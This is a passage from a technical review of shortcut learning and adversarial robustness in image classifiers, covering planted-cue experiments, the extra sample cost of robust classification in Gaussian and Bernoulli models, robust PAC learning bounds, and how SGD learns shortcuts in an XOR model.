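Their fairest comparison uses Navon figures, which are large letters built from copies of a different small letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Naming either letter has 26 possible answers and the same lowest possible error. The full training set had 2,875 pictures, and the smallest had about 144, or five to six per letter. Two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter.

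This counts against the broad claim that networks need more data to learn the overall shape people rely on than to learn local detail. It doesn't test the narrower claim about fragile rules. The small letters are as clearly drawn as the large one, so turning one small letter into another takes large changes to many pixels. A network that correctly identifies the large letter in ordinary test images may also still change its answer under a tiny perturbation.

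The same study shows that how hard a feature is to learn reveals little about how much a network uses it. Hermann and colleagues also trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. Among the pictures that each network assigned to either the shape class or the texture class, AlexNet's answer matched the shape in 28.2% and ResNet-50's in 19.5%. The usual training procedure uses random crops, which often cut off an object's outline. Training on central crops instead raised the figures to 37.5% and 28.4%.

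In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of sample size on which of two available rules a network learns. They trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds, in which 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. Random subsets of any size keep roughly the same correlation. They also kept the number of weight updates constant, so shorter training can't explain the results for small subsets, though it might in Thesing and colleagues' experiment with the step function.

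Dharmasiri and colleagues compared average accuracy with worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Having fewer pictures therefore hurt recognition of the bird more than it hurt use of the background, as the conjecture predicts for this kind of shortcut.

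The number of counterexamples could also explain the result. At a 95% correlation, 1,000 pictures include about 50 birds against the wrong background, and 200 pictures include only about 10. A small subset therefore has fewer pictures from which to learn the birds and fewer on which the background rule fails. Separating these effects would require one experiment that adds ordinary pictures while holding the number of counterexamples fixed, and another that adds counterexamples while holding the number of ordinary pictures fixed. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they had seen more pictures than the subset contains.

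With the size fixed, the choice of pictures makes a large difference. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected 40% of the Waterbirds training set in several ways. For two of them they first trained a network on the full set and ranked the pictures by how far its predictions were from the true labels:

| Selected pictures | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| As equal as possible across the four groups | 83.3% |
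| Those with the largest errors | 74.6% |
| Random | 58.2% |
| Those with the smallest errors | 30.2% |

The pictures with large errors include many counterexamples because the first network tended to rely on the background. Selecting these pictures raises λ, and selecting the easy ones lowers it.

But λ doesn't determine the outcome. Very small sets of hard pictures produced poor classifiers even though the correlation was weakest in those sets. Among small sets with equal numbers from each group, those made of the hardest pictures did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. A hard picture may be mislabelled, or so unusual that it helps little in learning the class. On a dataset of celebrity portraits the ranking reversed, with 79.0% for the easy pictures and 38.3% for the hard ones.

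### Strength and visibility of the cue

A cue that people can barely see can dominate a network's classifications. In their main experiments, Malhotra and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels and replaced one pixel in each, varying its position and colour slightly around values specific to the class. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, on these images. Both classified images almost perfectly when the pixel was in its usual place, but performed at or below chance when the pixels were swapped between classes. Without the pixel, VGG-16 performed close to chance and ResNet-101 somewhat better.

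This shortcut fails under a change of distribution. It also fails under perturbations that are small in Euclidean length, although the largest change to a single colour value may be close to 1. Moving the pixel alters two of the 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most √6, or about 2.4. By comparison, adding 0.01 to every colour value in the picture gives a length of 3.9.

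In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues first trained VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures until it labelled nearly 90% of the test pictures correctly. They then continued training with the planted pixel added to every picture. Accuracy fell to 0% on pictures with swapped planted pixels and almost to chance on pictures without a planted pixel.

The network had already learned the objects, so the number of examples needed to learn them can't explain this result. Part of the explanation may be that the pixel was more reliable than the network's own rule, which was wrong on about one test picture in ten, while the pixel was almost always right.

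The same network can use the objects for some classes and the pixel for others. When only three of the ten classes had the pixel, VGG-16 learned to label the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy. But for the three classes with the pixel, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below chance once Malhotra and colleagues removed the pixel. In the training set, a picture without the pixel always belonged to one of the other seven classes, which would explain the drop.

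Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, looked for the properties that make a network favour one feature over another. They drew three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles as features. Each class had two of these, for example a plus sign and a blue circle, so a network could use either to identify the class. They trained a ResNet-18 network on 300 pictures per class, then had it label pictures that combined features from different classes.

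The more pixels a feature covered, the more the network preferred it. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences swapped too. When they controlled for size, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture. A feature lost influence if its colour varied from picture to picture, if it resembled the feature of another class, or if it was missing from some pictures of its class.

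Wolff and Wolff describe a network's preference for a cue as signal minus noise, which would explain how a single pixel can compete with a whole airplane. The pixel has very little noise because it sits in nearly the same place with nearly the same colour in every picture of a class, while airplanes differ in outline, angle and colour. Their formula has no fixed weights, however, so it can't be used to predict how small a cue may become before the network stops using it.

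They also found that the choice of test pictures can produce an apparent preference for shape or texture. They tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on a well-known set of pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, in which the texture covers the whole background as well as the object. The network went by shape in 21.4% of its shape-or-texture decisions. When the texture outside the object was masked, the same network went by shape in 66.3% of them, and when the object was also shrunk to half its size, in 87.7%. The low shape percentages that Hermann and colleagues measured on pictures from this set may therefore partly reflect how much texture the pictures contain.

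A prominent cue can influence a network's predictions more than a more reliable cue does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes networks trained on 3,200 artificial examples, each a list of 100 numbers that encodes two features. The core feature matched the label in 90% of cases and the shortcut in 85%, so the core feature was wrong on about 320 training examples and the shortcut on about 480. But the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input.

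The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this excess grew with the number of layers. Purely linear models showed little excess reliance. The same bias appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as prominent as the square, even if that colour was the less reliable guide to the label. Hundreds of counterexamples to a shortcut therefore don't guarantee that a network will rely on the better feature.

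### The role of architecture

Which shortcut a network can use depends on how its layers process the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with 4,000 200×200-pixel pictures of a star or a moon. In training, stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons only in the other two. In the test, both could appear anywhere.

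A fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer, scored 100% in training and 51.0% in the test. It had learned to label objects by their position. In about half of the test pictures, the object was in a quarter familiar from training. If the network still labelled those pictures correctly, it must have mislabelled nearly all the others. Guessing on the others would have given it a score of about 75%.

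A convolutional network scored 100% on the same test. It averaged the outputs of its sliding filters over the whole picture, which discards most information about position, so it would not easily learn the location rule however many pictures it was trained on.

The fully connected network has the opposite difficulty, because it has separate weights for each pixel and must learn what a star looks like in each place. The training set contains no stars in two of the quarters, so more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. The location rule isn't especially simple either, because it depends on horizontal and vertical position together, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite quarters from the other.

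The convolutional network may have used a different shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the moons are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also separates the classes. Averaging over the picture makes this count easy. The test changed the positions of the objects but not their sizes, so a score of 100% doesn't show that the network learned their shapes.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, extended the comparison to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare every patch with every other. They added a white square of 4×4 pixels to each training picture in four standard datasets, at a different position for each class. All networks scored nearly perfectly with the square. Without it, vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks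 in between. Higher learning rates and longer training made the drop in accuracy larger.

The ranking applies to cues that depend on position, which convolutional networks are least suited to use. The measure can also make a network seem more prone to shortcuts when it would have learned the dataset poorly anyway. If every network scores close to 100% with the square, the loss in accuracy is roughly the error rate without it. Correcting for this would require training each architecture on pictures without the square and using its accuracy as a baseline.

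Small design choices also affect clean accuracy. Truong and Truong repeated their experiment at ρ = 0.95 with three versions of ResNet-18 that differ only in their normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Clean accuracy was 50.5% with one kind of normalization, 78.1% with another and 69.8% with none. The 27.6-point gap between the two kinds is larger than the 19.7-point drop between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.95 in their table. However, they trained each version only once, and part of the gap may come from how well each version learns CIFAR-10 without any shortcut.

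Changing a network's first layer can also remove most of its sensitivity to the pixel cue. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed filters that remove fine detail. The filters were modelled on cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars of a certain width. When the filters were coarse enough, accuracy was about the same whether the pixel was in its usual place, swapped or absent. However, overall accuracy was lower, and a brightness cue of the kind described above still had some effect.

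### Fragile features that predict ordinary labels

The planted pixel is useless on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose only useful features for ordinary photographs were fragile ones. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until a normally trained network labels it "cat".
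3. Add the altered photograph to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the new network labelled ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns added in the second step must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats, often enough to identify those photographs.

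Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, the labels were random, so the visible object didn't predict the label and the network could learn only from the fragile patterns. In the other, each class had a fixed replacement, such as cat for dog, so the visible object and the fragile pattern both predicted the training label. On ordinary photographs, the two point to different answers, and a network that followed the visible object would always be wrong. The network succeeded with this version too, which shows that fragile features can determine many of its answers even when robust ones fit the training labels.

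The comparison favors the fragile patterns because the second step deliberately strengthens them. In unaltered photographs they may be weaker relative to the visible object. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the training set, so it doesn't show that fragile features need fewer examples. Architectures also differed in how much they used these features. Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a ResNet-50, and architectures that learned more from the new training set were also easier to fool with perturbations made for that network.

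A network can also be unstable without relying on such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that add or remove predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Low robust accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that a network learned a fragile but predictive rule.

Whether a fragile feature is wrong depends on what the classifier is for. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If the goal is to label new photographs from the same source, a feature that labels them correctly is legitimate even if no person can see it, and nothing in the data marks it as a mistake. A rule based on such features can agree with the intended rule on every ordinary photograph. Under Thesing and colleagues' definition, it is then a false structure only if the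 set of possible inputs also includes perturbed photographs.

But people usually want a classifier to be stable as well as accurate, and one based on fragile features isn't stable, however well it predicts. A faint pattern may also come from the cameras or file compression behind a dataset and disappear in pictures from elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because their ordinary test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

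## Proofs that robust classification needs more samples

Experiments with planted cues measure how many pictures a particular network needs. A proof can cover every learning method, but only for pictures from a distribution simple enough to analyse. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution where one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. They proved that robust accuracy takes many more examples, whatever the method.

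### The Gaussian model

One class has a template θ, a list of d numbers, and the other class has the opposite template −θ. Every picture is a template with random noise on each pixel:

- label: y = +1 or −1, with equal probability
- picture: x = yθ + σg, where g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution

Pixels can take any value in this model, not just those between 0 and 1. With d pixels, the template has Euclidean length √d, as it does when every entry is +1 or −1. The noise level σ may grow with d, up to the order of d^(1/4).

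A simple learning method multiplies each training picture by its label and averages the results:

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n

Multiplying by the label turns every picture into a noisy copy of θ, so w is an estimate of θ with noise σ/√n at each pixel. The classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d for a new picture and answers with its sign. The product y(w·x) is positive when the answer is right. It follows a normal distribution with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

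standard accuracy = Φ( w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

With one training example, w·θ is about d and ‖w‖₂ is about √(d(1 + σ²)), so the fraction inside Φ is roughly √d/σ². If σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), this fraction doesn't change with d. The noise at each pixel can therefore grow with the size of the picture, and one example is still enough.

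For example, 100×100 pictures have d = 10,000. If the template entries are ±1 and σ = 6, the noise at each pixel is six times as strong as the template, and after one training example about 43% of the weights in w have the wrong sign. The classifier still labels 99.7% of new pictures correctly, because the errors in the weights largely cancel in a sum over 10,000 pixels.

### What a perturbation does to the score

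Suppose a perturbation may change each pixel by at most ε. The most harmful one moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers y(w·x) by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The classifier is robust on a picture only if y(w·x) is larger than this, so

robust accuracy at ε = Φ( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

The errors in w no longer cancel, because ‖w‖₁ adds up absolute values. The estimate from one example has ‖w‖₁ of about 48,500, compared with ‖θ‖₁ = 10,000 for the true template. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation lowers the average score from 10,000 to about −2,100.

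This ε is an eighth of the difference between the two templates at each pixel, and far below the noise. The formulas give the following accuracies for a typical training set:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 69% |
| 3 | above 99.99% | 90% |
| 4 | above 99.99% | 97% |
| 5 | above 99.99% | 99.4% |

The one-example classifier has a robust accuracy below 50%, which is worse than giving the same answer to every picture. Random perturbations do far less damage than worst-case ones, as Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers in general. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the score typically shifts by about 150, and accuracy stays near 99.7%.

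The gap between one example and five is small in absolute terms, but it grows with the size of the picture. When noise dominates the estimate, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n. The average score under perturbation is then positive only if

n > 0.64 ε²σ²

Since σ² can grow like √d, the number of examples has to grow like ε²√d. With 100 million pixels and σ = 60, one example gives 99.7% standard accuracy, but averaging needs about 150 examples to reach 50% robust accuracy and about 172 to reach 99%.

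Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for this averaging method to reach 99% robust accuracy, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range, one example is enough. The constants are very conservative, so the informative part of the theorem is how n grows with d. For 10,000 pixels and ε = 0.25, the theorem's bound is 400 examples and holds only if σ is at most 0.31, but by the formula above, one example is enough at that noise level.

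### A lower bound for every method

A better method than averaging might avoid the extra cost. Schmidt and colleagues showed that none can avoid it entirely. If the template is random, σ is of order d^(1/4), and n is below the order of

ε²√d / log d

then every method has an expected robust error of almost one half. The two bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log d.

The proof considers what a learner can know about θ after n examples. If each entry of θ is a standard normal draw, the best guess is the average w shrunk towards zero:

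μ = n/(σ² + n) · w

The remaining uncertainty is the same in every direction. Subtracting μ from every picture with label +1 and adding it to every picture with label −1 therefore gives both classes the same distribution from the learner's point of view, centred on zero, so no rule can tell them apart better than by chance. This perturbation is within the limit as long as no entry of μ is larger than ε. With few examples, the factor n/(σ² + n) is small, which keeps the entries of μ small.

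The probability that all entries stay within the limit gives the exact bound:

expected robust error ≥ ½ · P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε ]

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal draws. The largest of d such draws is about √(2 log d), which is where the logarithm comes from.

The bound gives no useful limit for the 100×100 pictures, because the largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 4, which makes the largest entry of μ after one example about 0.65, well above 0.25. With 100 million pixels and σ = 60, the bound shows that every method has an expected robust error of at least 45% after six examples. Averaging needs about 150 examples to do better than chance, so a better method could exist that needs between six and 150.

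The proof perturbs every picture of a class in the same way, so the bound also applies if nobody alters individual pictures but the templates shift by up to ε between training and testing. In this model, as with the brightness constant in the line pictures, the same mechanism makes a classifier fail under small perturbations and under a change of distribution.

The result also depends on the learner knowing nothing about θ in advance. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy than the model's data, and that a method with prior information about the right template could need fewer examples. Convolutional layers already build some information of this kind into a network.

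### Black-and-white pixels

To explain why networks had become fairly robust on some datasets but not others, Schmidt and colleagues analysed another distribution, the Bernoulli model. Every pixel and every template entry is +1 or −1, and each pixel agrees with its class template with probability ½ + τ. The model's standard sample complexity matches that of the Gaussian model when τ is about 1/σ, and one example is again enough if τ is at least of order d^(−1/4).

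With 10,000 pixels and τ = 1/12, each pixel agrees with its template 58% of the time. A classifier built from one example labels 99.8% of new pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is almost zero. Raising robust accuracy above 50% by averaging examples takes 12 of them.

At ε = 0.25, the linear rule isn't robust, however many examples it is trained on. Even with the true template, its average score is 1,667, and the perturbation lowers that by 2,500. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every linear rule has a robust error of at least one sixth once ε exceeds 3τ. For smaller ε, they proved that any method restricted to linear rules needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples. When ε is comparable to τ and τ is of order d^(−1/4), this bound is again about √d/log d.

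A non-linear step removes the problem by replacing each pixel with +1 if it is at least 0 and with −1 otherwise. A change of less than 1 cannot alter the sign of a pixel, so thresholding restores the original picture exactly. A classifier that thresholds first and then applies the one-example rule has a robust accuracy of 99.8% for every ε below 1. The robust sample complexity is therefore the same as the standard one, whereas in the Gaussian model it was about √d times larger.

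The line pictures of Fawzi and colleagues also have nearly black and nearly white pixels, so thresholding them at ½ erases a brightness constant of 0.01 and leaves only the line. A network that receives the thresholded pictures cannot learn the fragile rule based on the constant, but it still has to learn the line's direction. Thresholding works here because the designer knows in advance which differences between pixels don't matter.

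### Tests on digits, house numbers and photographs

Schmidt and colleagues tested these predictions in 2018 on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. SVHN was the best suited to studying large samples because it has more than 600,000 training pictures.

Schmidt and colleagues drew random subsets of increasing size, with equal numbers from each class. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained convolutional networks on each subset, using ordinary training for some networks and adversarial training with various limits on the perturbation for others. They used projected gradient descent to find harmful perturbations. It changes the picture in small steps that increase the network's error, and brings it back within the limit whenever a step goes too far.

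For each subset size and test perturbation, they recorded the best accuracy among all the networks. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

A network trained adversarially on the full CIFAR-10 training set reached about 87% standard accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, which was the best published result at the time. The same network labelled almost all its training images correctly under perturbation, so it was flexible enough to be robust on images it had seen. That robustness did not carry over to new images, as would be expected if the network had too little training data.

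MNIST has only slightly more training pictures than CIFAR-10, but networks reached around 90% robust accuracy on it, with a small gap between training and test accuracy, so the number of pictures alone doesn't explain the difference. The Bernoulli model may explain it, because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed filters that ignore small changes to a black pixel. The network then needed significantly fewer pictures to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

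These experiments measure what particular networks and training methods achieved, so they can't confirm the lower bound. Projected gradient descent may also miss the worst perturbation, which would make the true robust accuracy lower than measured. Still, the direction of the result agrees with later work. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and concluded that models need more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be only accurate. They also warn that most formal results rest on simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

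### Overlapping and separated classes

The Gaussian model has some overlap between the classes, so even the best classifier makes errors. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, measured how this overlap affects the number of examples. They allowed any template and any pattern of correlated noise. For independent noise with the same σ at each pixel, their two measures of difficulty are

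- standard signal-to-noise ratio: 2‖θ‖₂/σ
- adversarial signal-to-noise ratio: 2‖θ_ε‖₂/σ

where θ_ε is the template after every entry has moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. The best possible error is 1 − Φ(r/2), where r is the relevant ratio.

Dan and colleagues then asked how quickly a method can approach that best error. They proved that the excess, meaning the error above the best possible one, is of the order of

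e^(−r²/8) · d/n

apart from less important factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n for standard and robust learning alike, but the robust r is smaller. For example, if perturbations reduce r from 6 to 4, a learner needs roughly e^2.5, or about 12 times as many examples to reach the same excess.

Unlike plain averaging, their method also moves each entry of the estimated template towards zero by ε. Pixels with an estimated entry smaller than ε drop out, because a perturbation could reverse their contribution. Plain averaging keeps every pixel at its full estimated weight, so if the template's entries differ in size, it doesn't reach the best robust rule even with unlimited data. In the example with entries of ±1, this difference disappears, because shrinking changes every entry of the true template by the same proportion.

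Dan and colleagues' comparison depends on the best robust error being larger than the best standard error. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) asked whether robust classification still needs more samples when both errors are zero, which they consider more typical of real tasks. They studied data for which some linear rule labels every example correctly under every perturbation of size r.

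For such data, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If the whole dataset is no wider than a fixed multiple of the margin, a standard method needs only on the order of 1/α examples to reach an error of α, regardless of the number of pixels, d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that reaching a robust error of α can take at least on the order of d/α examples. For every method and every sample size n, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least on the order of d/n.

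The difficulty arises when the perturbations are as large as they can be without making the classes overlap. Many boundaries separate the unperturbed examples, but only one also classifies every perturbed example correctly. To find it, a learner has to see examples very close to the edge of each class, and the number it needs grows with the number of dimensions.

Robust classification no longer needs the extra samples if the classes are further apart than the perturbations require. Bhattacharjee and colleagues modified the perceptron, a method that corrects a linear rule after each mistake. Their version finds the worst perturbation of each training example and, if the current rule mislabels it, adds the perturbed example to the weights. The expected robust error is of order 1/n, with a constant that depends on the gap left between the perturbed classes and not on d. Learning to separate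 the same classes robustly can therefore take few examples when ε is small and many when ε is close to the limit.

### Guarantees for all distributions

All these lower bounds concern particular distributions. Another line of work starts from a family of classifiers and asks how many examples are enough for every distribution. The answer for standard learning depends on the family's VC dimension, here V, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, the number of examples needed is of the order of

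(V + log(1/δ)) / α

In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that robust learning is possible for every family with a finite V. But they also constructed a family with V = 1 for which no method that returns a member of the family can learn robustly, however many examples it gets. One such method is to pick the member with the fewest errors on perturbed training examples, which is what adversarial training tries to do.

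Their own method combined several classifiers into one outside the family, but the number of examples in its guarantee could grow exponentially with V. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. That paper also notes that larger perturbations don't always make learning harder. If a perturbation can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust, and choosing between such classifiers is trivial.

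Montasser (2026) removed the exponential growth, proving in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to V. His method draws many random samples from the training set, picks a robust classifier for each sample, and takes a majority vote. Shortly afterwards, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) reached the same bound by drawing the samples differently, giving each training example a 50% chance of inclusion. They also proved the best possible bound for families in which every classifier makes some errors.

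A single classifier may fail at some perturbation of nearly every new picture. Voting helps if classifiers trained on different samples fail at different perturbations, because then only a minority of them fail at any one perturbation. Montasser proved that, for a typical new picture, the share of classifiers that fail at any one perturbation shrinks roughly like V/n.

The vote may need many classifiers, whereas three are enough in standard learning. Montasser showed that for some families with dimension V, any method that uses the search for a robust classifier as a ready-made step needs 2^(V+1) − 1 classifiers, or 2,047 for V = 10. With fewer, the robust error can exceed 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many training examples there are.

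These results are compatible with the √d gap in the Gaussian model because they concern the worst case over distributions, while the gap concerns one particular distribution. For linear rules on pictures with d pixels, V is about d, so the worst-case guarantee for standard learning already requires on the order of d/α examples. With 10,000 pixels and an error of 1%, that is about a million, before constants. The Gaussian model needs far fewer, one example for standard accuracy and a handful for robust accuracy. Robustness adds nothing to the worst-case requirement because that requirement is already so large, but it can still multiply the number of examples needed on an easier distribution.

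For large networks, V is usually too big for such guarantees to be useful. The vote is the more practical idea. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that combining adversarially trained networks by vote might improve robustness on new pictures, but they leave this for future work.

### Weaker requirements and unlabelled pictures

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a weaker requirement than robust accuracy, under which a classifier may fail on a small share ρ of the perturbations. It proves that some families of classifiers can meet this requirement with no more examples than standard learning needs, even for arbitrarily small ρ. The one-example classifier in the Gaussian model makes this plausible, since it fails under the worst perturbation of most pictures but random perturbations hardly affect it.

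A learner can also save labels without weakening the requirement. Carmon and colleagues and two other groups showed in 2019 that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning needs only as many labelled examples as standard learning, as Dan and colleagues report. In the Gaussian model, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled pictures.
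3. Train a robust classifier on the newly labelled pictures.

With 10,000 pixels and σ = 6, one labelled picture gives a classifier that labels 99.7% of other pictures correctly. Averaging four pictures labelled by this classifier gives about 97% robust accuracy at ε = 0.25, almost the same as with four true labels. Robustness in this model therefore requires more pictures but no additional labels.

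The procedure would not correct a shortcut in the same way. If the first classifier sorts stripes by the brightness constant, it will also label new pictures by that constant, so every new label will be consistent with the shortcut.

### A trade-off that remains with unlimited data

Low robust accuracy doesn't always mean that a learner has seen too few examples. Sometimes no classifier can do better. Dan and colleagues give an example with noise of σ = 1 and two possible templates of length 6:

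- spread out: every entry equals 6/√d
- concentrated: one entry equals 6 and all others are 0

The best standard error is the same for both templates, about one in a billion. Suppose each pixel can change by up to 6/√d, which is 0.06 for 10,000 pixels. With the spread-out template, these changes can shift both classes to the same place, so the best possible robust accuracy is 50%. With the concentrated template, they reduce the decisive entry only from 6 to 5.94, so a nearly perfect robust classifier exists.

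In a case like the spread-out template, a learner that knew θ exactly would still fail to classify robustly. The bound of Schmidt and colleagues instead applies when the best robust classifier is nearly perfect and the learner lacks only the data to find it. Distinguishing these cases experimentally requires increasing the training set until robust accuracy stops rising. Even then, the training method could be causing the plateau.

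In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues described a model with one strong feature and many weak ones, in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose the label y and the strong feature are each +1 or −1, and they match 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is a normal draw with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. The sign of the weak features' average matches the label 99.87% of the time. But shifting every feature by 0.06 against the label can give the weak features the distribution of the opposite class, while leaving the sign of the strong feature unchanged.

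A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, but any classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. In 95% of perturbed pictures, the strong feature is still right and the weak ones now point to the wrong class. These look exactly like ordinary pictures of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, which make up 5% of ordinary pictures. A classifier that labels the perturbed pictures correctly must mislabel these ordinary ones, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In the remaining perturbed pictures the strong feature is wrong too, and labeling them correctly adds even less robust accuracy per point of standard error.

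This limit applies to every classifier, so more data cannot remove it. It disappears only if the perturbations become smaller or the strong feature becomes more reliable.

### Needing fewer examples is not the same as winning

The proofs show that robust classification can need more samples, but they don't determine which rule a network learns. In the Gaussian model, there is no separate shortcut to choose, because the fragile classifier from one example and the robust one from five both estimate the same template, and more data turn the first into the second. The conjecture of Thesing and colleagues concerns a different case, in which the fragile rule follows another property of the picture, such as its brightness. The Gaussian result shows that a classifier can be accurate and fragile without having learned such a false structure.

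The model with strong and weak features does contain two competing rules, and the robust one needs fewer examples. A method that uses only the strong feature needs three examples to determine, with more than 99% probability, whether that feature is positively or negatively correlated with the label, which is enough for 95% accuracy. Averaging the weak features takes about 480 examples to reach the same accuracy and about 1,700 to reach 99%.

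With enough data, a method that maximizes standard accuracy will rely mainly on the weak features, because they predict the label better. In this case the method learns the fragile rule even though that rule needs far more examples, and a larger training set makes the classifier less robust.

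## Why gradient training learns the shortcut first

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps. The order in which a network learns two rules depends on how strongly these steps favour each one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed training from the random starting weights, using data with one intended rule and one shortcut.

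### A rule with two coordinates and a cue with one

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR. The third coordinate is the cue, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, the counterexamples. All other coordinates are random.

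The correlation between the cue and the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 for λ = 0.1. x₁ and x₂ each have zero correlation with the label, because each is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the other is. They predict the label only when used together. If d = 100 and the relevant coordinates aren't given in advance, a learner has 100 single coordinates to check, but 4,950 pairs.

The cue is a linear rule, like the brightness constant in the pictures of Fawzi and colleagues, and the XOR is a quadratic one, like the line's direction. Unlike the brightness constant, however, the cue is as stable under small perturbations as the rule it competes with. Reversing the cue takes a change of more than 1 in x₃, and reversing the XOR takes a change of more than 1 in x₁ or x₂. The cue fails only when the distribution changes. The model can therefore show whether training favours simple rules, but not whether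 it favours fragile ones.

### How the weights move

The network has one hidden layer, and each unit outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum w·x, as in the step-function experiment. The network multiplies each unit's output by another weight, a, averages the results, and outputs the sign of the average. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the best direction for each step from a small batch of examples. Each batch contains only new examples.

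At the start all weights are small, the network's outputs are close to 0, and every example has the same influence. A unit is active, meaning its weighted sum is positive, on about half of the inputs. Each active input pushes the unit's cue weight w₃ by an amount proportional to a·y·x₃. The average push is

a(1 − 2λ)/2

which is 0.4a for λ = 0.1. The push on w₁ is proportional to a·y·x₁, which equals −a·x₂. This averages out to zero unless the unit is active more often for one value of x₂ than for the other, and that depends on w₂. The result is about −0.4a·w₂/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the unit's list of weights. A random starting weight is typically 1/√d of that length, so with d = 100 the push on w₁ is about 0.04a, a tenth of the push on the cue weight. The gap widens in proportion to √d.

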